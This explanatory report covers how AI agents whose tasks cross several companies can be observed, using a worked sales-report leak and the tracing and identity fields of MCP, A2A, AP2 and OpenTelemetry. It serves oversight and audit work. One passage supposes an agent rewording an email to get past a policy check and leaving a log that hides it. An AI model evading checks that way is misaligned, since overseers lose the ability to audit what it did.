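# Who can observe an AI agent whose work crosses many vendors and platforms

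## How one agent's task comes to cross many companies

An AI agent is software that pursues a task in a loop: a language model proposes a step, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as the test of whether a program is an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study commissioned by Australia's government. By that test, a program that sends one prompt and prints the reply is not an agent. The model, the tools and the computing behind an agent often come from different companies, and the agent may act on the systems of still others. Each company records its own part of the work. An invented but ordinary office task shows how these records end up spread across so many companies.

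### The sales report

A manufacturer runs an agent for its office staff. One employee needs the quarter's sales written up for an outside distributor.

1. The employee asks the agent for a quarterly sales report and tells it to post the result to the distributor's online portal.
2. The agent sends the request to a language model that runs on a cloud company's machines. The model's reply names the next action. The agent returns to the model in this way before every later step.
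3. Through a tool server for the manufacturer's file store, the agent reads the sales spreadsheet. It also reads a table of staff pay.
4. Through another tool server, which a software vendor runs, it looks up customer records.
5. It hands the figures to a layout agent that belongs to a different company and gets back a finished document.
6. It posts the document to the distributor's portal.

The next morning someone at the distributor opens the report, finds confidential pay figures in it and telephones the manufacturer.

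The core of the case comes from an example in Mishra and Sharad's *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026). An agent asked to summarise fourth-quarter sales reads a sales file, searches the customer database, opens a compensation table and shares a detailed breakdown in a broad chat channel. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar example, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the recipient reports a day later that the email disclosed too much. The company then has to find out what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues judge that most deployed agent systems would not let the company answer these questions with confidence.

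Step 5 is the least typical part of the example. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026. They found that companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, and that agents dealing with outsiders mostly did narrow jobs, such as answering customer queries from a handbook. The consultation was small, and the market is changing quickly. Steps 2 to 4 involve several companies without needing a second agent.

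### The terms

The manufacturer is the *operator*, the company or person that runs the agent and sets its task (called the "deployer" in some laws). The *model provider* is the company whose model determines the agent's next step, which may not be the cloud company whose machines run that model. A *tool server* is a service that carries out actions for an agent, such as reading a file or sending a message. A *log* is a system's dated record of its own activity. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of model calls, tool calls, messages and effects in pursuit of one task. Here it runs from the employee's request to the document's arrival in the portal, including whatever happened inside the layout agent.

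*Delegation* is a grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. Mishra and Sharad stress that it can outlast any single run of the software. If the employee had asked for the report every quarter, the January and April runs would be separate but fall under one delegation. An agent can also pass authority on, as this one does in step 5.

An *affected third party* is someone who has no contract with the agent's operator but whose systems or interests the agent touches. The distributor is in a better position because it has a supply agreement and a phone number to call. If the agent had mistakenly posted the file to a stranger's server, the stranger would have been an affected third party, with no agreement and no number to call.

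### What each company holds

How the operator buys the model determines which company receives the text of the model calls. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and according to AWS's *Data retention*, the model provider does not receive the prompts or the answers. For three models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS itself keeps both for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because the provider requires human review as a condition of access. For the Claude models that Microsoft's comparable service, Foundry, hosts on Azure, Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Both clouds offer Claude Opus 4.8, so a purchasing decision unrelated to oversight determines whether Anthropic handles the manufacturer's prompts.

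Whoever runs the model receives a great deal of what the agent reads, because the agent includes it in the next prompt. The pay table therefore probably passed through the cloud in full. But Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a model vendor observes only what crosses its own interface. The vendor can see the model's proposal to post a document but can't directly observe the posting.

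Tool servers receive much less information. Most of the relevant traffic can run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Under MCP's design principles (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the program that hosts the agent. A sample request on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes the tool's name, the search term, and the calling program's name and version, but not the reason for the search.

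For the hand-off in step 5, the two agents might use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between different companies' agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller gets a description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

The table is based on the assumptions that the cloud provider runs the model as Bedrock does, except where noted, and that every company logs everything it can.

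| Party | What it can record | What it never receives | Could it stop the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the manufacturer) | The employee's request, each model reply, each tool call and its result, the document as posted | The layout agent's inner workings; what the distributor's staff do with the document | Yes, at every step up to the posting |
| Model provider | Nothing of this task; each model call, if it runs the model itself | The prompts and answers; if it runs the model itself, only the direct view of what the agent did | No; if it runs the model itself, it could refuse calls or suspend the account |
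| Cloud | The text and time of each model call, and the account and role behind it | Confirmation that the agent carried out what the model proposed | Yes, by refusing the next model call |
| File tool server | Which files the agent requested, when, and what went back | The employee's request, the customer lookup, the report's destination | It could refuse to return the pay table, and nothing later |
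| Customer-records tool server | Each lookup and its result | The employee's request, the file reads, the report's destination | Only its own lookup |
| Layout agent's company | The task and figures it got, its own agent's work, the finished document | The source files; the employee's request and the destination, unless the first agent passes them on | It could decline the task or send it back with a query |
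| Distributor | The upload, the account that made it, who opened the document | Everything before the upload | It could quarantine the document on arrival, before staff open it |

The power to stop the task and the knowledge needed to judge it were held by different companies. The file server could have withheld the pay table, but it could not tell whether the request was for a sales report or a payroll review. The layout company had the pay figures but did not know who was going to read them. The cloud provider could have cut the agent off mid-task, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a search for breaches of AWS's and the model providers' terms, followed by a request for information sent to the customer's email address and possibly a suspension. A manufacturer leaking its own payroll would be unlikely to trigger this process. Only the operator had both the task's purpose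 and the pay figures, but they were in an automated process that nobody may have been watching.

### Four abilities inside "oversight"

Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agent activity visible enough that the humans responsible can interpret it and intervene. That definition combines two abilities, and people commonly use the word for two more. A company can have one of the four without the others.

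*Watching live* means receiving the agent's activity as it happens, in a form that a person or a program can follow. It doesn't by itself create a record. Microsoft offers zero data retention for Claude on Foundry, under which no copy of the prompts or answers remains. With that option, the company that had processed the pay table would have nothing to look up on the morning of the telephone call.

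*Reconstructing afterwards* means rebuilding the trajectory from whatever records survive. Having a log does not guarantee that this is possible. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. They also imagine that their email agent first tried to send a different message, triggered a policy check, changed the wording and got a human's approval on the second try. If the log contained only the final email, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had run cleanly or evaded the check.

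*Attributing* means tying an action to a person or company. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, breaks this into who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool it used and under whose authority, and adds that an agent acting for a user is not the user. Chocron and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the link from an observed action to the customer account that paid for the model calls. The victim sees only the actions, and the vendor, which holds the account records, has no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at the same time. In the sales case, that link is easy to make because the upload used the manufacturer's own login. It is harder to tell, within the chain, whether the employee's wording, the agent's file permissions or the layout agent brought the pay figures into the document.

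*Intervening* means stopping or changing the next step. According to Chocron and colleagues, a model vendor that has found the account can warn the operator or throttle, suspend or shut down the agent. Intervention doesn't always require attribution, since a portal can reject a file without knowing whose agent sent it. But it has to be fast. Reid and colleagues observe that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a human can step in, and steps 3 to 6 might take a few minutes. A control that acts that quickly has to be software in the agent's path, such as a *gateway*, which sits between an agent and its tools and can record or block calls.

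Nian and colleagues add that timing also limits what can be observed. Before a run, an inspector can examine code and settings but not behaviour. During the run, software can observe and block actions, but only within the system it belongs to. Afterwards, an investigator can combine evidence from many systems but cannot recover what nobody recorded.

### Six logs and no single record

The model provider in the example has no log, because the cloud ran the model. Suppose the other six companies each kept a full log and handed it over. This is a generous assumption. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that logging of full prompts and answers is off by default, and that once the customer turns it on, the records go to storage in the customer's own account.

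The six logs identify the same events differently. The cloud's log records an account, a role and a request number, and a task label if the caller added one. The file server's log records a program name and version, the layout company's a task number, and the distributor's a portal login. An investigator would have to match entries by time and content, which works well enough while the agent does one job at a time.

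A colleague in personnel might ask the same agent, that same afternoon, to prepare a pay review. The file server's log would then show the agent opening the sales spreadsheet and the pay table a minute apart. The agent may have opened the pay table for the sales report, in which case its file permissions were too wide. Or it may have opened the table properly for the pay review, and the figures then got into the sales report through some shared memory. These faults need different repairs, but the file server's log is consistent with both. Mishra and Sharad illustrate this ambiguity with five events in two applications, all by one user and one agent within a short time. The events form one task when grouped by time, two when grouped by application, and five when grouped by the identifiers in the logs. They write that existing mechanisms provide "records, not delegation-aware structure". The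 operator's own log might show which explanation is right, if its software recorded at the time which request each call served.

Missing fields can also make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed. For example, a company might allow pay data to leave only with a manager's approval. If no log has a field for approvals, Nian and colleagues would class the case as undecidable from the record, rather than as compliance or violation, however many events the logs contain.

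Records of an agent's work can be scattered even within a single firm. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a mortgage lender with separate agents for credit, income, property valuation and the final decision. Each logs to its own database, whereas a single agent would have left one log of the whole decision. A lender can order its departments to use a common format, but across companies somebody has to take on the job of setting one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives that job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out the work. In the earlier example, that is the manufacturer. The manufacturer might fail because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the company that hands out the work cannot compel another vendor's closed system to disclose its reasoning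 or internal checks. A contract could oblige the layout company to disclose them, and Reid and colleagues count contracts and platform terms among the ways to govern a link between organisations. They note that a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no governance at all.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A protocol or telemetry specification defines which fields a message or record can carry, but not whether companies fill them in. Proofs can establish that a set of logs does not contain the answer to a question, provided the logs meet the proof's assumptions. Experiments measure how often logs lack the answer in a set-up the researchers chose. Vendors' documentation and observation of running systems are closer to practice, but the documentation describes what a vendor intends to do, and both go out of date within months. Incident reports show how investigators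 joined actual records across companies, though the reports are usually written by a company with a stake in how the incident is described. Legal texts establish who must keep a record or hand it over, but not who does so in practice. Proposals for monitoring across companies show what their designers think they could build, and a prototype's results are weak evidence about what rival firms would agree to run.

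## Protocol specifications: what agents and tools tell each other

The six logs in the sales case had no common identifier that would let an investigator match their entries. Such an identifier would have to be sent with the requests. Two protocols cover most of those requests: MCP for the calls to the tool servers in steps 3 and 4, and A2A for the hand-off to the layout company in step 5.

The Agentic AI Foundation now oversees both MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, set it up in December 2025 around founding projects that included MCP, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2025). A2A began at Google in April 2025, absorbed a competing protocol from IBM that August and reached its first stable version in March 2026. It moved to the foundation in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Agentic AI Foundation's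 *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that A2A has more than 150 partner organisations, some of them direct competitors. Both protocols reflect the fact that rivals can agree on a message format more easily than on opening their systems to each other.

Protocol specifications use capitalized keywords to mark how binding a rule is. Implementers have to follow a MUST rule to conform to the specification. They may set aside a SHOULD rule for a good reason, and a MAY rule is optional.

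### One tool call, field by field

In step 4 the manufacturer's agent looks up customers on a vendor's server. Under the MCP version dated 28 July 2026, the lookup is a single web request with a body and some headers, which are short labelled lines that come before the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client, the program that hosts the agent, to send three MCP headers with such a call:

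- `MCP-Protocol-Version`, the date of the version in use
- `Mcp-Method`, the kind of request, here `tools/call`
- `Mcp-Name`, the name of the tool, here perhaps `search_customers`

The body repeats the method and name from the headers and adds a request number, the search terms and a block of metadata called `_meta`. Gateways and monitoring tools can read the method and name without opening the body. A server that processes the body must reject the request if the headers and body don't match, so a client can't show the gateway a harmless tool name and then call a different tool. The tool's maker can also mark arguments, such as a sales region, that clients must copy into the headers.

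Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires each request's metadata to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, meaning the optional features it supports. A server must refuse a request that lacks either. The client's name and version are recommended (SHOULD) but not required. The project's release announcement describes each request as carrying "client identity", which is stronger than the final text. *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a migration guide for the project's TypeScript toolkit, confirms that servers built with the toolkit accept requests with no client name.

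Even when the name is included, the protocol does not verify it, and the specification advises against relying on it for security decisions. The vendor's log might attribute the lookup to "OfficeAgent 2.1", but any program could send that name. An access token, a credential that the client sends with its calls, is much better evidence of whose account was in use. But MCP recommends, and does not require, that servers reached over the web follow its authorization rules.

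The request number does not uniquely identify an action. A sender may reuse a number once it is no longer waiting for the reply. The same action can also appear under two numbers. If the vendor's tool needs a confirmation from the employee, the server returns a question, and the client sends the original call again with the answer and a new number. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must also reissue the call under a new number. An investigator who counted entries in the vendor's log could therefore count one lookup twice. In the confirmation case, the server can link the two entries by putting its own identifier in a string that the client must send back unchanged.

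MCP reserves some metadata keys, but none for the employee's request or its purpose. Companies can define their own keys, though the vendor would have to know what the manufacturer's key meant.

### What the July 2026 version removed

Under the previous version, a client opened each connection with a handshake to exchange versions and capabilities with the server. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later call. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was mandatory and the session identifier optional.

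Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both as removed. The maintainers removed them to make servers easier to scale. A session tied the client to the vendor machine that issued the identifier, and the machines needed a shared store of sessions. Each request now carries the version and capabilities, so any machine can answer it. A client can learn a server's features in advance by sending a `server/discover` request, which every server must support. To keep information between calls, a server issues a *handle*, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

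The session identifier could help an investigator group the calls that one client made to one server. In the sales case, it might have shown whether the file server's reads of the spreadsheet and the pay table served the same request, provided the manufacturer's software opened a new session for each employee's request. If the software kept one session open all afternoon, both reads would have had the same identifier even if they served different requests. In either case, each server issued its own identifiers, so they could not connect the file server's log to the customer-records vendor's. Removing session identifiers therefore makes it harder to group calls within one server's log but makes very little difference to tracing work between companies.

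The new version of the protocol lets clients mix unrelated requests on one connection and forbids servers from treating a connection as a conversation, so a shared connection doesn't show that requests belong together.

Handles make up for some of the loss. The model has to read a handle and repeat it, so the handle appears in the text of the model calls as well as in the tool server's log. An investigator could use it to match the cloud's log to the server's, which was not possible with a session identifier that stayed in a header. But servers issue handles only when they need to keep state between calls. Reading a spreadsheet or looking up a customer doesn't require that, so the sales case would probably contain no handles.

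The maintainers deprecated the protocol's logging feature, which lets a tool server send log messages to the client. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. A server must now send no log messages unless the client opts in as part of the request, which the TypeScript client does not do by default.

Local tool servers are supposed to write to their error stream instead. For structured records, the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, an open standard and toolset for producing and exporting records of what software did. When the server belonged to another company, the old messages still went to the operator, though they were a poor audit record because the vendor's developers chose what to include. OpenTelemetry records go wherever the vendor's engineers send them, which will usually be the vendor's own systems.

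### Fixed names for the trace identifier

MCP's best prospect for linking calls across companies is *trace context*. In OpenTelemetry, a *span* records one operation, and a *trace* is a set of spans that share an identifier, with each span linked to its parent. Trace context consists of the identifiers that travel with a request so that the next system can add its spans to the same trace. MCP reserves three metadata keys for it: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`.

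The names come from SEP-414, a proposal that documented what several toolkits already did. According to the proposal, without a written rule one toolkit might send `traceparent` while another added a prefix to it, and the trace would break where the two met. The release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a trace that starts in the host application, follows a tool call through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appears as a single tree of spans.

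In the sales case, this could resolve the ambiguity over the pay table. Suppose the manufacturer's software starts a new trace for each employee's request and sends the trace identifier to both tool servers. The sales report and the pay review would then have different identifiers, and the file server's log would show which task the pay table was opened for. The customer-records vendor would also have the same identifier as the file server, which was not possible with session identifiers.

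The companies also have to send their spans to the same place to produce the single tree. If the manufacturer and the vendor each keep their own, an investigator can use the shared identifier to match the entries, but only after someone has obtained both sets.

The final text makes trace context optional. Its only MUST on the subject requires clients that send the trace context keys to follow the format rules of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Servers don't have to record the keys or pass them on. MCP's required headers also omit them, so a gateway that reads only those headers can read the tool's name but can't identify the trace the call belongs to.

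Tracing therefore depends heavily on what the toolkits do by default. The Ruby toolkit passes the keys through unchanged but leaves the tracing to the developer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. For the Python toolkit, Kludex (2026) wrote a change that automatically inserts trace context into outgoing requests, though the software records spans only if the developer sets up an OpenTelemetry tool. TypeScript developers who upgrade to the new toolkit still get the 2025 protocol, including its handshake, until they choose the new protocol. Investigators will probably find both protocol versions in use for some time, sometimes on the same server.

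A standards proposal can't become final until the project's conformance test suite has a matching scenario, and the official toolkits are scored using the same suite. A good score shows that a toolkit can handle a field correctly, but not that a company using the toolkit fills the field in.

### Permission to connect and the record of what followed

MCP gives companies firmer control over which connections an agent may make. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced that an extension of that name was stable. It gives the decision to the company's *identity provider*, the service (Okta, for instance) through which staff log in to their work software. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the sequence, which in the sales case would run like this:

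1. The employee logs in to the agent's software with a work account.
2. The software asks the identity provider for permission to use the customer-records server. The identity provider checks the employee's role and groups against company policy and issues a signed statement.
3. The software exchanges the statement for an access token at the vendor's authorization server.
4. The agent calls the customer-records server with the token, as many times as it needs to.

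Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the signed statement as asserting that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". The statement also identifies the client more reliably than the self-reported name in the metadata. According to Anthropic's documentation, the identity provider puts a fixed client identifier into every statement, and the vendor's authorization server has to recognise that identifier.

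The identity provider takes no part in step 4. Its records would show that the employee's software obtained access to the file store and the customer-records server, but not that the agent opened the pay table, what it did with the figures or where it posted them. The token can limit what the agent may do on a server. A narrow enough limit on the file store would have blocked access to the pay table, but someone would have had to set it beforehand.

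The documentation also states that withdrawing an employee's access takes effect immediately, but that can't be quite right for every deployment. The tool calls in step 4 go straight to the server, so an access token the vendor has already issued might keep working until it expires, unless the vendor can cancel it.

Even so, companies get a record that they often lacked. Ordinarily, when one application obtains access to a user's data in another, that access is not visible to the identity provider, according to a draft standard from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. The extension brings those grants into one place. It is optional and off by default. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. The clients included Claude and Visual Studio Code, and a handful of vendors, including Atlassian and Figma, supported the extension on their servers.

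The launch post from Model Context Protocol (MCP) advertises "one auditable trail across every connector". That claim holds for decisions about access. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published in September 2026 by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Duraphe credits the extension with turning access into an enforceable central decision. But Duraphe also argues that MCP has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, and that many companies will find out only during an incident that they can't establish what an agent did or who authorised it.

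The maintainers would probably agree with the criticism of logging, since they are retiring MCP's own logging in favour of an outside standard. The criticism of tracing is too broad if it means that MCP has no convention, because the July version specifies both the names and the format. But Duraphe's complaint is still justified in one respect, because the convention is optional for every participant and so an investigator can't rely on it much.

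A post from the Agentic AI Foundation presents the same change as progress, with observability moving "toward the tools teams already use". This makes sense for a company that runs both the agent and the tool servers. But when a vendor runs the server, its team and the manufacturer's team probably already use different tools. Another post from the foundation acknowledges that visibility and control become harder when a connection crosses an organisation's boundary.

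### What one agent tells another

The foundation's announcement of A2A's move describes more links between companies' agents than Reid and colleagues' consultation did. It reports that Huawei has adopted A2A as the protocol between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to integrate with such assistants. The announcement is promotional, but it names products from separate companies.

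In step 5, the manufacturer's agent reads the layout agent's *agent card*, a file that describes who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It then sends a message with the sales figures. The work becomes a *task* with an identifier, a state and a history, and the layout agent returns the finished document as an *artifact*. Each task has a *context identifier*, which groups the tasks of one conversation.

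A2A thus has the kind of grouping identifier that MCP gave up. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that since version 1.0 a caller can list all the tasks in a context, whereas before, a caller that lost its task identifiers lost the work. On the morning of the telephone call, the manufacturer could use this to retrieve the records of its dealings with the layout company, if the layout company had kept them. The distributor could not, because the list includes only tasks the caller is authorized to see.

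Version 1.0 also introduced signed agent cards, which let a caller check cryptographically who issued a card. The foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". A valid signature would show the manufacturer that the layout company issued the card, but it would not show how the agent behind it behaves.

Tracing is optional in A2A, as it is in MCP. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* says that clients and servers "should" take part in distributed tracing and log the task and trace identifiers on both sides. This guidance puts trace context in the web request's headers, whereas MCP puts it in the metadata. If the layout agent uses MCP tools, its software has to copy the trace identifiers from the headers into the metadata, or the trace stops at the layout agent.

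A caller needs an extension to the protocol to find out what the other agent did. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a traceability extension whose main element, the `ResponseTrace`, is a structured log of the agent's actions in sequence. With it, the manufacturer could receive a list of the layout agent's steps. The developer aion publishes a different extension, also named Traceability, that only sends trace identifiers forward with the request. Under its rules, servers should not return trace data, and the extension relies on the parties matching their records in a shared logging system. A contract that called for "the A2A traceability extension" would need to specify which one.

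Some frameworks let users choose how much to disclose. In the one that tRPC Group maintains, the user can enable an extension that reveals the steps of execution. Otherwise, the framework sends only final results. The layout company would therefore decide how much the manufacturer sees, unless their contract already specified this.

### Why A2A lets agents keep their workings private

A2A deliberately lets agents work together without revealing how they work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this as a guiding principle, "Opaque Execution", under which agents rely on declared capabilities and exchanged information. The project's introductory page, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, gives security and intellectual property as the reasons.

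The layout company has a commercial reason to withhold a full record of prompts and tool calls. It sells its agent's skill, and the record would show a customer or competitor much of how to copy it. Withholding the agent's memory and plans also protects privacy. The agent may serve other manufacturers, and its memory or its plan for a job could include their material, so keeping these hidden protects each customer's material from the others.

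In the sales report example, the manufacturer can find out whether the layout agent put the pay figures into the document, because it holds both the message it sent and the artifact it got back. If the figures were in the message, the error occurred before the layout agent received it. After a leak of confidential pay data, the manufacturer's lawyers would also want to know whether the layout agent stored the figures, included them in a prompt to another company's model or passed them to a subcontractor's agent, but the manufacturer can't tell this from A2A's ordinary messages.

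The same principle applies when an agent misbehaves. If a task reaches its completed state with a good-looking document attached, the caller has no sign of what the agent tried along the way. To find out, the caller would have to rely on the other company's account, or on an extension whose entries that company's software writes.

### Signed consent for payments

Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A to shopping through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which handles payment authorization with *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. A merchant or bank can use a mandate as evidence of the user's consent without relying on the agent's own log.

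An AP2 mandate could show that a user approved an order without showing how the agent chose the shop. AP2 also would not help in the sales case, which involves no payment. MCP has no standard field in which a tool server could receive the employee's instruction, signed or unsigned.

The table applies the rules to the sales report, assuming the manufacturer has switched on enterprise-managed authorization and uses A2A for the layout step.

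| Protocol | Field | Who sees it | Required? | Authenticated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Method and tool name | Manufacturer, its gateway, the tool server | Yes | No; the server checks that headers and body match |
| MCP | Arguments, such as a file name or search terms | Manufacturer, the tool server, and the cloud through the model's reply | Depends on the tool | No |
| MCP | Client name and version | Manufacturer, the tool server | No, recommended | No, self-reported |
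| MCP | Request number | Manufacturer, the tool server | Yes | No, and the client may reuse it after the reply |
| MCP | Trace context | Manufacturer, and each tool server it sends the keys to | No | No |
| MCP | Access token | Manufacturer's software, the tool server | No, recommended for web servers | Yes, if the server checks it |
| MCP with enterprise-managed authorization | Signed statement of user, client and server | Manufacturer's software and identity provider, the vendor's authorization server | No, opt-in | Yes, by the identity provider's signature |
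| A2A | Agent card | Manufacturer, layout company | Yes, though it may be unsigned | Only if signed |
| A2A | Task and context identifiers | Manufacturer, layout company | Part of every task | No signature; only authorised callers can list tasks |
| A2A | Trace context | Manufacturer, layout company | No, recommended | No |
| A2A with Google's traceability extension | The layout agent's steps | Layout company, and the manufacturer if the extension is on | No | No, self-reported |
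| AP2 | Mandate | Nobody, as the task involves no payment | Only for AP2 payments | Yes, by digital signature |

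## Telemetry standards: what OpenTelemetry records about an agent

MCP and A2A can both carry a trace identifier from one company to the next, but neither protocol specifies what the receiving company records. OpenTelemetry provides a common format for that record. Engineers first used its tracing tools to find slow or failing parts of large web applications, and the project has since added conventions for language models, agents and MCP.

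### How spans make a trace

A span has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of attributes. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of its trace and the identifier of its *parent*, the span that caused it. The first span in a trace has no parent.

In step 4 of the sales report, the manufacturer's software opens a span when it calls the vendor's customer-records server and closes it when the answer comes back. The server opens another span when the request arrives and closes it when it replies. If the server's span contains the identifier of the manufacturer's span, a program that later obtains both can nest the server's span under the manufacturer's. The spans' times also show how much of the wait happened inside the server.

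Each system records one parent link per span, and tracing software later assembles the full tree of spans from those it receives. This suits work spread over many machines because no machine needs information about all the others, but one missing link can detach a whole branch.

### Inside a traceparent header

The identifiers travel in a short string called `traceparent`. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines the format and gives this example:

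`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The hyphens separate four fields, all in hexadecimal digits:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` is the *trace-id*. It is 16 bytes long and should be unique worldwide.
- `00f067aa0ba902b7` is the *parent-id*, 8 bytes long, which identifies the caller's span.
- `01` holds the flags. The last bit is the *sampled* flag, and a 1 there means that the caller may have recorded this request.

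Suppose the manufacturer's software generates this trace-id when the employee's request comes in. For the customer lookup it opens span `00f067aa0ba902b7` and sends the string above, which MCP puts in a request's metadata under the rule that SEP-414 wrote down. The vendor's server opens a span with a new identifier, say `b9c7c989f97918e1`, and records `00f067aa0ba902b7` as its parent. When the server queries its database, it sends a string with the same trace-id and its own span's identifier in the third field:

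`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b9c7c989f97918e1-01`

The file server, the layout company and the distributor's portal receive the same trace-id with other parent-ids. If every company records its spans and sends them to one place, the result looks like this, with shortened names and a single `chat` line for all of the first agent's model calls:

```
invoke_agent OfficeAgent               manufacturer
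├─ chat                                manufacturer
├─ execute_tool read_file              manufacturer
│  └─ tools/call read_file             file tool server
├─ execute_tool read_file              manufacturer
│  └─ tools/call read_file             file tool server
├─ execute_tool search_customers       manufacturer
│  └─ tools/call search_customers      customer-records vendor
│     └─ database query                customer-records vendor
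├─ invoke_agent LayoutAgent            manufacturer
│  └─ invoke_agent LayoutAgent         layout company
│     ├─ chat                          layout company
│     └─ execute_tool make_document    layout company
└─ execute_tool post_document          manufacturer
   └─ receive upload                   distributor
```

A companion field, `tracestate`, lets the companies use different tracing products. Each product adds an entry in its own format at the left of the list and passes the other entries on. If the trace later returns to a product, that product can use its entry to find where it last handled the trace.

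### The conventions for generative AI

Trace Context standardises the links between spans but not their contents. Two vendors could record the same model call under different names, and a search for one name would miss the call recorded under the other. OpenTelemetry (2026) defines *instrumentation* as the code that observes an application and creates telemetry. Its *semantic conventions* provide shared names for what that code observes, and its protocol defines how systems exchange the telemetry.

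OpenTelemetry set up a group for generative AI in April 2024, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The group started with calls to language models and has since added agents, MCP tool calls and the evaluation of answers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. The table lists the main attributes from both documents as they stood before the conventions moved to a new location in mid-2026.

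| Span | Required | Expected or recommended, mostly when available | Only if someone opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent`, running an agent | Operation, provider | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model; token counts | Text of the messages |
| `chat`, calling a model | Operation, provider | Conversation identifier; model requested and model that replied; token counts; reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages in and out, list of available tools |
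| `execute_tool`, running a tool | Operation | Tool's name and type; identifier of the call | Arguments and result |

OpenTelemetry requires few attributes. A tool span, for example, doesn't need an attribute for the tool's name, although the recommended span name includes it.

The provider attribute can also mislead, because it is based on the information available to the instrumentation and may differ from the actual model provider. Calls through AWS Bedrock, for example, should have the value `aws.bedrock`, so an investigator has to work out whose model it was from the model's name.

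Agent spans give more information about where an agent ran. A call to a remote agent service should have the kind `CLIENT`, while an agent inside the caller's own process can have the kind `INTERNAL`. The manufacturer's spans alone would indicate that the layout agent ran remotely, even if the layout company never sent a span.

OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for MCP, which define one span for the client and another for the server. The spans record the MCP method, such as `tools/call`, and the tool's name. Versions of the conventions from early 2026 also include an attribute for the session identifier, but it will stay empty when both sides use the July version of MCP.

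None of the listed attributes for a model call identifies the employee who asked for the report or the authority the agent acted under. A developer can add custom attributes for both, but these have the same drawback as custom keys in MCP's metadata. Researchers have proved that traces do not reveal delegation, so adding more spans would not supply the missing information.

### Why prompts and outputs are missing

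OpenTelemetry says instrumentation should not, by default, capture a model's instructions, the user's messages or the model's output. Its reasons are that this text is sensitive and often large, that storing it can be expensive or raise regulatory problems, and that a company may want different people to have access to operational data and to users' data.

Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. In the sales case, the tree shows that the agent called `read_file` twice, but not the most important fact, that the second file was the pay table. An investigator might guess from the token counts that the agent had read something long. Content capture would have to be on before the incident, because it can't be applied retroactively.

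A company that wants to keep the content can put the text in the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best for manageable volumes where privacy rules allow it or do not apply, as in testing before release. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting a reference in the span. The manufacturer could then let engineers see the tree but allow only its investigators to open the prompts.

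References work less well between companies. The conventions listed a common format for them as still to do, so one company's software may not be able to interpret another's references. The instrumentation may also let users filter or shorten messages, so a span that includes a message may not contain all of it.

If a company installs code to upload content to external storage, the instrumentation should run that code whether or not it keeps the span. An investigator could therefore still find the prompt with the pay figures even if the company had discarded the trace. The upload code has access to the span, so it can save the trace-id beside the text. Without the trace-id, the investigator would have the prompt but couldn't place it in the tree.

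### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists the conventions as "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository that now holds them. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the move happened in June 2026 and lets the conventions change on their own schedule. Wang adds that the new repository still marked them as Development and had no official release as of 21 August.

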